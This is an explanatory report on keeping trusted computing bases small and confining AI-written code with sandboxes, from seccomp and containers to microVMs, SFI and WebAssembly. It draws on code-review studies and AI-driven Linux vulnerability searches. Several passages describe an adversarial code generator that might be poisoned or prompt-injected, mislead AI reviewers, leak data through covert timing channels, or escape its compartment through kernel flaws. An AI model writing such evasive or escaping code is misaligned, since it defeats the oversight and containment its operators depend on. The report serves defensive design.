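# Small trusted cores for large AI-written systems: how far confinement can replace reading the code

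## Reviewing code that AI writes faster than people can read

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software and configuration that must be correct for a stated security property to hold. Since the early 1970s, designers of secure systems have tried to keep the TCB small and isolate everything else, so that a fault elsewhere cannot break the property. They first developed this approach for shared military computers, and it has since influenced web browsers, smart cards and operating systems. It now matters for everyday software development because AI systems write much of the code that companies ship, and the people who review code before release are falling behind.

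In code review, a developer submits a change as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a shared codebase, and a colleague reads it and comments, asks for revisions or approves it. Reviewers look for defects, but teams also rely on review to spread knowledge of the codebase. How much of this reading a better-confined design could replace depends on what the reading was supposed to catch and how much of it still takes place.

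### Review under load

The most detailed record, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of using AI tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with no limit on spending on the tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. About 90% of pull requests by then carried the firm's label for AI authorship. He and colleagues link only part of the rise, a factor of about 1.46, to each developer's own use of AI, and this estimate varies with the statistical method.

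Total volume grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. What reviewers did with the extra load shows in the share of pull requests that received each kind of attention:

| Kind of review | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
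| Automated review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, but roughly doubled the number of approvals given without comment. A typical approval also covered more code, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The firm kept pace mainly by letting changes bypass the human review queue, which never regained its earlier speed.

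Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, because such counts miss incidents and defects that have not surfaced. This gap is serious for security because nobody repairs a vulnerability until somebody notices it. The firm was an unusually favourable setting for AI tools, so its gain in output is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

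Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted authoring, and 22% found it easier. 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. One developer said in an accompanying interview, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line."

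Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-authored pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in repositories with both AI and human authors, the AI-authored pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than the human-authored ones (71% against 65%). The larger difference was in who reviewed them. Among pull requests that got a review, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-authored ones and 25% of the human-authored ones. Including those reviewed by both humans and AI tools, the shares were 42% and 47%. However, about a quarter of the human comments on AI-authored changes were instructions to a coding agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, so counting such comments as review overstates how much people scrutinized the code.

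One obvious response is to have AI review the code too. At the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% of respondents had tried this, and most thought it improved the quality of their reviews, but using it was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The tools are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed in the history of real projects, and gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced them. On the open-source part, the best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model of five months earlier. For bugs that the original review had missed and that were found only after the merge, the best rate was still 64.2%. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs required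 knowledge of the surrounding project.

The benchmark gives no human detection rate to compare with these, because a person eventually found every bug in it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) repeats an older Microsoft figure that only 15% of reviews identify a potential defect, but this isn't a detection rate, because many changes contain no defect. The best AI reviewer misses more than a quarter of known bugs in public code, and a single missed bug may be enough to break a security property.

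### Making the part to be checked small

Checking an answer can take far less effort than producing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm a factorisation by multiplying two numbers, even if finding it took a long search. Checking code by reading it lacks this advantage. The effort grows with the length of the change and with everything the change touches, and understanding an unfamiliar program can take nearly as long as writing it.

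People can keep up with review if most of the code cannot affect the property they care about. Suppose an AI system writes a 40,000-line program that reads a company's invoices and posts the amounts to its ledger, and the company wants to be sure that no invoice leaves its network. If the program runs with an employee's ordinary permissions, any of its lines, or any library it loads, could open a connection and send a file, so somebody would have to read all of it. The company could instead run the program in a compartment with no network access, one channel for incoming invoices and one for outgoing ledger entries. Instead of reading the 40,000 lines, it would then have to check the mechanism that maintains the compartment, the hardware beneath it, the configuration that defines the two channels, and whatever handles the ledger entries afterwards, since an entry could contain the text of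 an invoice.

A rough comparison of review effort shows why confinement matters more as AI writes more code. If AI writes *N* lines and each takes *c* effort to review, reading everything takes *cN*. The confined design takes *CK + pM*, where *K* is the number of lines in the trusted core, *C* is the much greater effort needed to check each of those lines thoroughly, *M* is the number of permissions granted, and *p* is the effort needed to review each permission. When *N* doubles, the effort of reading everything doubles, but *K* stays the same. The saving disappears if the core is large, because *C* is high, or if every new piece of code needs new permissions, because *M* then grows with *N*.

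The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, needless exposed code becomes 10 to 100 times as great a liability, so defenders should shrink both that code and the TCB. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes and develops this argument, though the essay's author builds products of the kind it recommends. The multiplier is assumed rather than measured, but the case for shrinking the TCB doesn't depend on the exact number. When attackers search faster, an organisation has less time to shrink an oversized TCB that it could once have left for later.

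### Where the concepts come from

The people who worked out these ideas often assumed that the code might be hostile. In 1972 a study panel under James P. Anderson, reporting to the US Air Force on computers that many users shared, described the *reference monitor*: a mechanism that checks every access, that programs cannot bypass or alter, and that is small enough for an analyst to establish that it has no flaws. Peter Denning later said that Anderson took the concept from a 1972 paper Denning wrote with G. Scott Graham, and that Denning himself owed it to Jack Dennis at MIT.

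The monitor enforces a *policy*, which states what each component may do. In the invoice example, the policy permits only the two channels. A reference monitor enforces its policy exactly, even if the policy is a bad one.

*Confinement* means limiting what a program can do or reveal, whatever code it contains. Butler Lampson's 1973 note on the confinement problem considers a customer who gives private records to a service written by someone else, and wants the service to do its job without passing the records to its author. An access check cannot prevent such a leak, because the program has to read the records to work. Lampson observed that the program might write them to a file, hide them in the bill it sends the customer, or signal them by varying how heavily it loads the machine. The last is a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication.

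Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) turned experience of this kind into design principles. The best known is *least privilege*, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. Another is *economy of mechanism*, the rule that the protection mechanism should be simple and small. They reasoned that ordinary use of a system does not reveal unwanted paths of access, because ordinary users do not try them. Somebody therefore has to inspect the protection mechanism line by line, which is practical only when there is little of it. Saltzer and Schroeder still relied on close reading, and wanted a design that made it feasible where it mattered most.

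John Rushby's separation kernel (1981) reduced the core further. A *kernel* is the small core that everything else depends on. It may be a proof kernel, which checks proofs, or an isolation kernel, which separates programs. Rushby's was an isolation kernel, meant to make one computer behave like several separate machines connected only by the communication lines the designer had laid. An analyst could verify the separation once and then reason about the few components that carry traffic across it. seL4, an isolation kernel whose code researchers proved correct in 2009, continues this line of work. Rushby also used the term "trusted computing base" for an operating system's kernel and the processes it allows to override the access rules.

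The US Department of Defense made the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) official in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book). The 1985 edition defined the TCB as all the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy, and it required a reference monitor for its highest grades. It also noted that enforcement depends on entering the policy's parameters correctly, so even a perfect mechanism protects the wrong things if its settings are wrong.

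### Forbidden actions and wrong results

A reviewer who reads a pull request tends to ask at once whether the code can do forbidden things and whether it does its job correctly, but the two questions call for different evidence. The compartment around the invoice program keeps invoices inside the network, which settles the first question for that one property. The program can still read 1,000.00 as 100,000 and post the error through a channel it is allowed to use.

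To judge whether the amounts are right, someone needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what a component must do, to check its code or effects against. If the property is that every ledger entry matches its invoice, then all 40,000 lines of the invoice program belong to the TCB, unless an independent check on the entries takes the program's place. Because what belongs to the TCB depends on the property, a claim that a system has a small trusted core is incomplete without a stated property.

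Human reviewers already seem to be focusing more on whether the results are correct. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% agreed that they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. An isolation kernel cannot check this, because the answer depends on what the software's users need.

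The evidence also has to fit the threat model. Under a threat model of honest error, mistakes are unintended and occur regardless of who will check the code. Tests and partial review are quite useful here, and the detection rate for past bugs is a reasonable guide to the rate for future ones. The other threat model assumes an *adversarial generator*, a source that can produce deliberately harmful code as well as mistakes. An AI model could become one if someone tampered with its training data, if a document it read while working contained hidden instructions, or if training gave it harmful tendencies that its developers did not detect.

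The 71.9% that Yang and colleagues measured offers little reassurance against an adversarial generator, because the bugs in their benchmark came from the ordinary history of software projects and were not designed to get past a reviewer. An attacker could deliberately cause some of the failures they describe, such as AI reviewers trusting a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. Confinement has the advantage that it does not depend on reading the code's purpose correctly. A compartment without a network connection blocks both deliberate and accidental leaks.

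That advantage lasts only as long as the compartment holds, and an adversary tests it much harder. A faulty program will hardly ever happen to perform the exact steps that exploit a flaw in the isolation kernel, or encode a password in the timing of its disk reads, but deliberately harmful code may do either. A compartment that is strong enough to contain honest mistakes can therefore be too weak for an adversarial generator, even when the policy and the code look the same in both cases.

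## What the trusted part of a system contains, and whether less of it means fewer holes

A compartment is only as strong as its trusted computing base (TCB), and a program can have a different TCB for each security property. Security engineers usually distinguish secrecy (nobody reads data without permission), integrity (nobody changes it without permission) and availability (the service keeps working).

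### One program and three TCBs

Suppose a company's payroll office signs a file of salary payments and stores it on a server. Every night a small program on the server reads the file, encrypts it so that only the bank can read it, and sends it over the internet. The bank decrypts the file and checks the signature, which no longer matches if anyone has changed the contents.

The server runs a *microkernel*, an isolation kernel that keeps only basic mechanisms such as memory protection and message passing. The file system, the device drivers and the network stack (the code that divides data into packets and sends them) run outside it as separate programs with limited permissions. These parts have to be correct for each property:

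| Part | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll office's computer, which signs the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server hardware and boot software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microkernel and its permission settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| The program and its encryption library | Yes | No | Yes |
| File system and disk driver | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network stack and network driver | No | No | Yes |
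| Bank's software, which decrypts and checks the signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who takes over the network stack sees only encrypted data, so they cannot read the salaries. If the attacker alters the data, the bank rejects the file. The attacker can still discard every packet, so the payments never arrive. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, give a similar example to explain why a compromised network stack may threaten only availability.

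This holds only if the payroll office dates each file before signing it and the bank refuses repeats. Otherwise the attacker could resend last month's file, which has a valid signature. The hardware must also limit which parts of memory the network card can reach. Even then, the size and timing of the messages stay visible.

Above all, the network stack has to run apart from the program. In Linux, which runs Android phones and most cloud servers, the isolation kernel also contains the file systems, drivers and network stack, all running with full control of the machine. Engineers call this design *monolithic*. An attacker who takes over the Linux network stack can read the salaries from the program's memory before the program encrypts them, so in Linux the stack is part of the TCB for secrecy.

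A designer can also shrink a TCB without removing any code. If, before storing the file, the payroll office encrypted it so that only the bank could read it, none of the server would be in the TCB for secrecy, because the server would never hold readable salaries.

Data that cannot stay encrypted has to be protected by isolation, and how much trusted code this removes depends on where the designer draws the boundary. Lie (2005) roughly estimates the effect in *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*. An application on an ordinary computer depends on millions of lines of operating system code and is exposed to millions more in other applications. Moving it into its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate operating system, removes the other applications but leaves the operating system underneath. Lie's estimate falls to tens of thousands of lines, a reduction of about 100 times,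 only when the security-critical component is separated from the rest of the application and run on a minimal operating system of about 10,000 lines.

### Estimating bugs from lines of code

The usual argument for a small core is that more code contains more bugs. Biggs and colleagues cite published estimates that range from an average of 6 faults per thousand lines down to a best case of 0.5. They apply the best case to Linux, which had about 26 million lines when they wrote. The same calculation works for a microkernel of 9,000 lines, the size of seL4:

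- Linux: 26,000 thousand lines × 0.5 = 13,000 faults
- Microkernel: 9 thousand lines × 0.5 = 4.5 faults

At 6 faults per thousand lines, the calculation gives 156,000 and 54 faults. The ratio stays at about 2,900 to 1 because the calculation assumes the same fault density for both, so the ratio only restates the difference in size.

That assumption is weak. The densities come from studies of other software, and Biggs and colleagues doubt that anything as complex as kernel code comes near the best case. Also, many faults are not vulnerabilities, because they cause only a wrong result or a crash that no attacker can use.

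The comparison is also between a complete operating system core and a small part of one. The 9,000 lines include no file system, network stack or ordinary device drivers. A microkernel system that did everything Linux does would still need them, and might contain about as many bugs in total. Its benefit would be to limit what an attacker gains from each bug. Even the four or five faults left in the microkernel could compromise the whole system, because every compartment depends on it. This is why seL4's developers set out to prove its code correct.

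### What a microkernel would do to known flaws

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure this benefit. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a critical rating in late 2017, meaning a score of at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. They then imagined a system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, and judged how much each flaw would harm an application there that had no bugs of its own and needed a network, storage and a display. If a flaw might let an attacker run code, they assumed that it did.

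Two authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled any disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information, so the percentages are of the other 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates the flaw | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminates it if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the damage to the availability of one service | 19 | 17% |
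| Limits the damage, but secrecy or integrity is still at risk | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for a wireless accessory. A malformed network message could make the driver copy far too much data into memory, which on Linux could give an attacker control of the whole machine. On a microkernel, the attacker would gain only the driver's few permissions, and the application did not depend on that driver. Verification, a proof that the code meets its specification, matters for flaws in jobs that a microkernel must do itself, such as managing memory permissions. One of the five flaws that the design did not affect was in a touchscreen driver. It let an attacker rewrite the phone's boot software and so take control before any isolation kernel started.

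A design with a verified microkernel would eliminate 40% of the flaws, and 96% would no longer be critical. The 96% includes the 43 flaws that could still expose or alter data held by a service the application uses. Only 57% of the flaws would be either eliminated or reduced to a loss of availability.

These results describe a system that nobody had built. Biggs and colleagues counted the Linux flaws it would avoid, but could not count the flaws it would introduce, such as a wrong permission setting or a bug in the messages between services. They also assumed an application that trusts those services as little as possible, and they acknowledge that most existing applications do not. The results depend heavily on this assumption. In the text, they rate one file system flaw as a threat to availability alone, because a careful application would encrypt its files, but in their results table they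 list the same flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity as well.

The authors also belonged to the research group that develops seL4. They do not report how often the first two raters agreed, and their stated uncertainty of about nine percentage points accounts for the small sample but not for bias in the ratings. The 40% is therefore best read as an informed estimate of what a well-built system could achieve, made by people with a stake in the answer.

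### 948 flaws from one search

The 115 flaws were those people had found and reported by 2017, and AI systems can now search far more intensively. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one run of an automated system on Linux. The run found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and it cost about $1.2 million in model usage charges.

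Linux had grown to more than 40 million lines by then. AI agents first selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* puts this at about 7% of the total, and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* puts it at about 2.8 million lines. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws in this code and reproduced 1,724 of them. Further agents then built working attacks, and OpenAI counted 948 after grouping those that relied on the same flaw.

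OpenAI has a commercial interest in these numbers, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like marketing. In an early run, human reviewers also found that 20 of 200 successes claimed by the agents had used a different flaw from the one assigned. But the total has some outside support. When the ten-day analysis ended, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for 43, and people were publicly discussing another 299.

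All 948 flaws are local, which means an attacker needs a limited account on the machine and cannot use them alone to break in from the internet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026). This limit gives little protection to a company that runs AI-written code, because the code is already on the machine. If the AI that wrote the code is adversarial and the company relies on Linux to confine the program, any of these flaws that the program can reach is a possible way out.

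OpenAI's run does not show how many of the flaws a microkernel would have contained. The 40% from Biggs and colleagues can't be applied to them, because severity scores are higher for flaws that attackers can exploit remotely, and OpenAI's are all local. To find out, someone would have to rate the new flaws the way Biggs and colleagues rated theirs.

The run does show how much the number of known flaws depends on the search, so a short list may mean only that nobody has looked hard. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws of this kind at a cost of $513,690. The October run found more than five times as many, although developers had spent the three months between the runs strengthening the code. The official counts have risen too. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports an increase from around 500 vulnerabilities in version 6.9 to nearly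 2,000 in version 7.2, and attributes it to better detection rather than worse code. TechSpot gives a lower figure for version 7.2, just over 1,500.

### Lines, reachable code and rate of change

Line count is the easiest way to compare trusted cores, and it gives some idea of how much code a reviewer or a proof has to cover. But it depends on the counting method. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024) reports about 24 million lines for one version of Linux, while Biggs and colleagues put an earlier version at 26 million. *KASR* (2018) notes that source counts include code that never becomes part of the running kernel, and counts executable instructions instead.

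Small systems have the same problem. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), which describes a system for running Haskell programs on small ARM chips, counts the lines in its TCB but leaves out the compiler, C library, linker and assembler, which are also part of it. Even without these, the count includes about 13,000 lines from an existing library, compared with 4,548 written for the system itself. *safeL4* (2026) presents a microkernel of 11,688 lines, of which only 1,765 are "unsafe" code that bypasses the programming language's usual safety checks. According to the paper, neither the source count nor the amount of code in the finished system fully represents the TCB, because the design also rests on other assumptions.

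The code an attacker can reach is a better guide than total size to where an attack can begin. *SeCloak* (2020) describes a small isolation kernel that controls a phone's peripherals. The kernel has just under 15,000 lines, but Linux, which runs beside it, can make only two kinds of request to it. A reviewer can examine both closely, and an attacker who controls Linux has few other places to start. Hu and colleagues, who work on checking effects at a narrow interface, argue that size is not the useful comparison.

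OpenAI's agents also used reachability to decide where to search, and found roughly one flaw per 3,000 lines of the code they selected. They did not search the other 93%, so the run doesn't show whether that code is safer. In a separate test on a hardened version of Linux with less exposed code, the agents still produced 21 attacks that gave full control, for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, compared with about $1,280 each in the main run. The two runs differ too much in scale to be used to measure the effect of the hardening, but they show that reducing the exposed part of a large kernel can leave serious flaws within reach. On a monolithic kernel, one such flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

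How often code changes determines how long a careful check of it stays valid. The earlier comparison of review effort counted the effort of checking the core, *CK*, only once, which is right only if the core stays the same. Linux receives more than 75,000 changes a year, or over 200 a day. Kernels in the L4 family, which includes seL4, grew from about 6,000 lines to 9,000 in twenty years, so a laborious check of one can stay useful for much longer. But stability does not make unchecked code safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

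For AI-written code in a compartment, reachable code is the most useful of these measures, because the program can attack only what it can reach. Reviewers still need a list of the parts that must be correct for the chosen property to hold. The line count of those parts indicates how much work it takes to check them, and their rate of change indicates how often someone has to repeat that work.

Fixing flaws adds to this work, because Linux's maintainers have to evaluate each patch that OpenAI's system proposed before it changes the trusted core. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

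## Sandboxes and what each kind still trusts

A *sandbox* confines a program on a computer that it shares with other software. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host (the computer outside the sandbox) the program can still reach. To see the differences, suppose the invoice program runs on a Linux server and has to write a single ledger entry to a file.

To write to a file without a sandbox, the program makes a *system call*, a request to the host's isolation kernel (the host kernel). The host kernel checks that the program has opened the file for writing. Its file system code then works out where the data belongs on the disk, and a driver sends it there. Linux has about 340 system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), and the same monolithic host kernel handles all of them.

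### Restricting a process

Linux has two built-in ways to restrict a process (a running program). *Seccomp* filters its system calls, and *Landlock* limits which files it can reach. A seccomp filter cannot easily check the name of the file a program asks for, so the coding tool Cursor uses seccomp to block unsafe calls and Landlock to protect files (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

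Under these restrictions, Landlock checks the program's rights when the program opens the ledger file, and seccomp checks each system call. A permitted write then goes through the host kernel's usual file system and driver code to the disk. All of that code stays in the TCB, along with the filter rules and the program that installs them.

In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh use seccomp's strictest mode to confine zlib, a widely used compression library. The confined process can only read, write and exit, and the host kernel kills it if it makes any other system call. It can't open a file, so it sends its output through a pipe to a trusted program, which writes the file. Ordinary program loading and memory allocation use forbidden calls, so Kelly and Fuh had to build the library into the confined program and supply a simple memory allocator.

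Even this sandbox does not guarantee that the output is correct. A hijacked compression library could replace "attack at dawn" with "surrender now" before compressing it. It could also send data designed to exploit a flaw in the trusted program that reads it.

A library can also run code as it loads, before the process has given up its other system calls, and that code can open a file to use later. Kelly and Fuh therefore restrict their claims to libraries that are vulnerable but not malicious. Against an adversarial generator, a separate trusted program would have to impose the restrictions before any generated code loads.

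### Containers

A container uses Linux *namespaces* to show a program only its own files, processes and network connections. Docker, the best-known container system, adds a seccomp filter that blocks 40 to 50 system calls and leaves about 300 available, by shayon.dev's count.

When the invoice program writes its entry, the call passes the filter and enters the host kernel, which looks up the file in the container's own directory tree. The same file system code and driver that serve the rest of the host then write the entry. A namespace hides other programs' files but does not protect the kernel code that implements it.

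The container runtime, which sets up the namespaces and starts the program, also has to be correct. A flaw in runc, the standard runtime, disclosed in January 2024, left a reference to the host's files open when a container started. A program inside could reach those files even though its namespaces were intact. Three more runc flaws in 2025 let containers write to protected parts of the host. Settings also matter, because Docker's "privileged" mode switches off the seccomp filter and several other restrictions.

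### gVisor and its second kernel

gVisor puts another isolation kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process and handles about 200 Linux system calls itself. It is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and needs only about 70 of the host's system calls for its own work.

For the ledger entry, gVisor intercepts the program's call and passes it to the Sentry. According to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry cannot open host files, so it sends a request to a companion process called the Gofer. The Gofer may return a reference to the open file, which the Sentry uses through standard system calls, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. The data then goes through the host kernel's file system and driver.

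An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry and then get past the limits that Linux places on it. By gVisor's account, one of these limits is a filter that normally prevents the Sentry from starting other programs or making network connections through the host kernel. But an attacker can still reach the host code that carries out the write, and a flaw in the Gofer could expose files outside the sandbox. gVisor also does not protect other services the program may contact. Its *Security Model* warns that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a vulnerable service is available over the network.

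The extra layer slows programs down. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that simple system calls were 2.2 times slower in gVisor than in ordinary containers, and file opens were 216 times slower. gVisor has since changed how it intercepts calls, so these figures are a better guide to which operations it slows than to its current speed.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and exposes little code. Amazon's Firecracker is the main example of software that creates and runs microVMs. Each microVM has its own guest kernel, which serves only the programs inside it.

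The invoice program's write goes to the guest kernel, which turns it into a request to a virtual disk. The processor then leaves the guest and returns control to KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM notifies Firecracker, which reads the request and writes the data to a file on the host. The host kernel's file system and driver then put the data on the physical disk.

An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has access only to the virtual devices, so the guest kernel is outside the TCB for protecting the host. The TCB includes the processor's virtualization features, KVM, Firecracker, and the host kernel code that handles Firecracker's files and network traffic. A small helper program, the jailer, removes Firecracker's privileges and confines it with namespaces and seccomp to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over.

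Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that the monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, starts an application in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per microVM. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs every AI agent's job in its own Firecracker microVM, reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

In October 2026, iTnews reported that a researcher had broken out of a Firecracker guest through a flaw in the host kernel, with Firecracker running without its jailer. Although Firecracker is a small virtual machine monitor, its isolation still depended on the host kernel. Separate virtual machines can also leak information to each other through timing.

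### Software fault isolation

The methods so far rely on the processor's memory protection to keep the confined program out of other programs' memory. *Software fault isolation* (SFI) builds the separation into the program's own machine code, which lets trusted and untrusted code share one process. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993). It works in four steps:

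1. The trusted runtime, which loads the untrusted module, gives it a region of memory whose addresses all start with the same digits. In hexadecimal notation, the region might run from 2A000000 to 2AFFFFFF.
2. Before every instruction that writes to memory, the compiler inserts code that forces the address to start with 2A. This is *masking*. An attempt to write to 7F001234 goes to 2A001234 instead, so it can damage only the module's own data. The compiler could instead insert a check that stops the module when an address is out of range, which is slower but reveals the error. If secrecy matters, reads need the same treatment.
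3. The compiler restricts jumps, because the module could otherwise jump straight to a write and skip the masking. Native Client, a sandbox that Google built for its browser, divided x86 code into 32-byte blocks and kept each mask in the same block as the instruction it protected. Whenever the program calculated a jump target, inserted code rounded the target down to the start of a block, so execution could never land between a mask and its instruction.
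4. The compiler leaves out instructions that make system calls. The module has to call fixed entry points in the runtime, which decides whether to carry out each request.

A compiler is a large program, and one missing mask would break the isolation. SFI avoids trusting the compiler by adding a *verifier*, which checks the finished machine code before it runs. The verifier rejects the code if an instruction crosses a block boundary, a write or calculated jump lacks its mask, a fixed jump lands inside a protected sequence, or a forbidden instruction appears. The runtime then prevents the module from changing the verified code.

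The verifier's check does not depend on what the program is for or on whether a compiler, a person or an AI model produced the machine code. If the verifier wrongly rejects a safe program, the mistake inconveniences the developer but does not weaken security. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) reports a verifier of fewer than 600 C statements, including the x86 instruction decoder.

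Small verifiers can still be wrong, especially for an instruction set as complicated as x86. To address this, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012) built *RockSalt*, a replacement for Native Client's verifier. They modeled part of the x86 instruction set mathematically and proved that any code RockSalt accepts stays inside the sandbox. RockSalt was also smaller and faster than the original. Its guarantee depends on the model matching real processors, and on the tools that checked the proof and turned the verifier into a running program.

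To save the ledger entry, a module under SFI calls the runtime, which checks the request and makes an ordinary system call. The verifier, the runtime, the host kernel and the processor all have to be correct.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable code format that browsers, and increasingly servers, use to run untrusted programs. A module can access only its own block of memory, which it addresses by offset from the block's start. To enforce this limit, the compiler that turns the module into machine code adds bounds checks, or the runtime surrounds the block with unused addresses so that an access outside it causes an error. Jumps can go only to places the format permits, and return addresses lie outside the memory the module can write to.

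A WebAssembly module cannot make system calls. To save a ledger entry, it calls a function the runtime provides, passing a file handle (a capability-style interface) and the position of the data. The runtime checks both and then makes the system call. Only the module lacks kernel access, though shayon.dev describes the arrangement as having no kernel access at all. The host kernel still handles the write, and a mistake in the runtime's function could open the wrong file.

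In the usual design, the compiler is trusted too. Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) removed most of the need to trust it with VeriWasm, which checks x86 machine code after a WebAssembly compiler has produced it. They proved its method sound and described its deployment at Fastly, a company that runs customers' code on its servers. In *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) instead proved that a compiler, vWasm, produces only code that stays in its sandbox.

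These proofs do not cover the functions through which a module reaches files and networks. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues (2023) built *WaVe*, a runtime that provides these functions, and proved that they respect the module's memory boundary and its limits on file and network access. Their proof does not cover the host kernel, which carries out the requests.

How much a sandbox slows a program depends on its design. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reports an average slowdown of 7% for SFI on 64-bit ARM processors. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that WebAssembly in browsers ran a standard set of programs 45% to 55% slower than ordinary machine code, although part of that gap came from less efficient compilation rather than isolation.

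### The methods compared

Every method in this table trusts the host kernel and the hardware, so the second column lists only what else must be correct. A dash means the cited works give no figure.

| Method | Also trusted | Size | Interface to the host | Measured overhead | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp, strictest mode | Program that starts the sandbox and reads its output | — | 3 system calls | — | False output, code that runs before the restriction |
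| Seccomp with Landlock | Launcher, rules | — | Depends on the rules | — | Flaws behind permitted calls |
| Docker container | Runtime, settings | — | About 300 system calls | — | Flaws behind permitted calls |
| gVisor | Sentry, Gofer | — | About 70 system calls | Simple calls 2.2 times slower, file opens 216 times slower (2019) | Vulnerable services the program can contact |
| Firecracker | Firecracker, jailer | About 50,000 lines | A few virtual devices | Under 125 ms to start, under 5 MB of memory | Host flaws behind the devices, timing leaks |
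| SFI | Verifier, runtime | Under 600 statements for Native Client's verifier | Runtime's entry points | 7% on ARM | Errors within the module's own memory |
| WebAssembly | Compiler or verifier, runtime | — | Functions the runtime provides | 45–55% in browsers (2019) | Errors within the module's own memory |

The overhead figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked. The interface column better indicates how much an attacker can try, although one virtual network device can expose a lot of host code. shayon.dev recommends gVisor or a microVM for AI-generated code on shared servers, and calls Docker with seccomp sufficient only for code that someone has already reviewed.

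That ranking is based on how the systems are built rather than on a count of successful escapes. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, considers microVMs stronger than containers because the confined program cannot call the host kernel directly. It does not rank microVMs against Seatbelt, the policy-based sandbox built into macOS, because that comparison depends on the threat model.

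### What AI coding tools use

Most AI coding tools that run on a developer's own machine restrict processes instead of starting a virtual machine. On macOS, Cursor rejected virtual machines because they started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers because they would run only Linux programs. *Sandlock* (2026) similarly argues that, on Linux, setting up a container or microVM can be excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Sandlock's design goal is to start in under 10 milliseconds.

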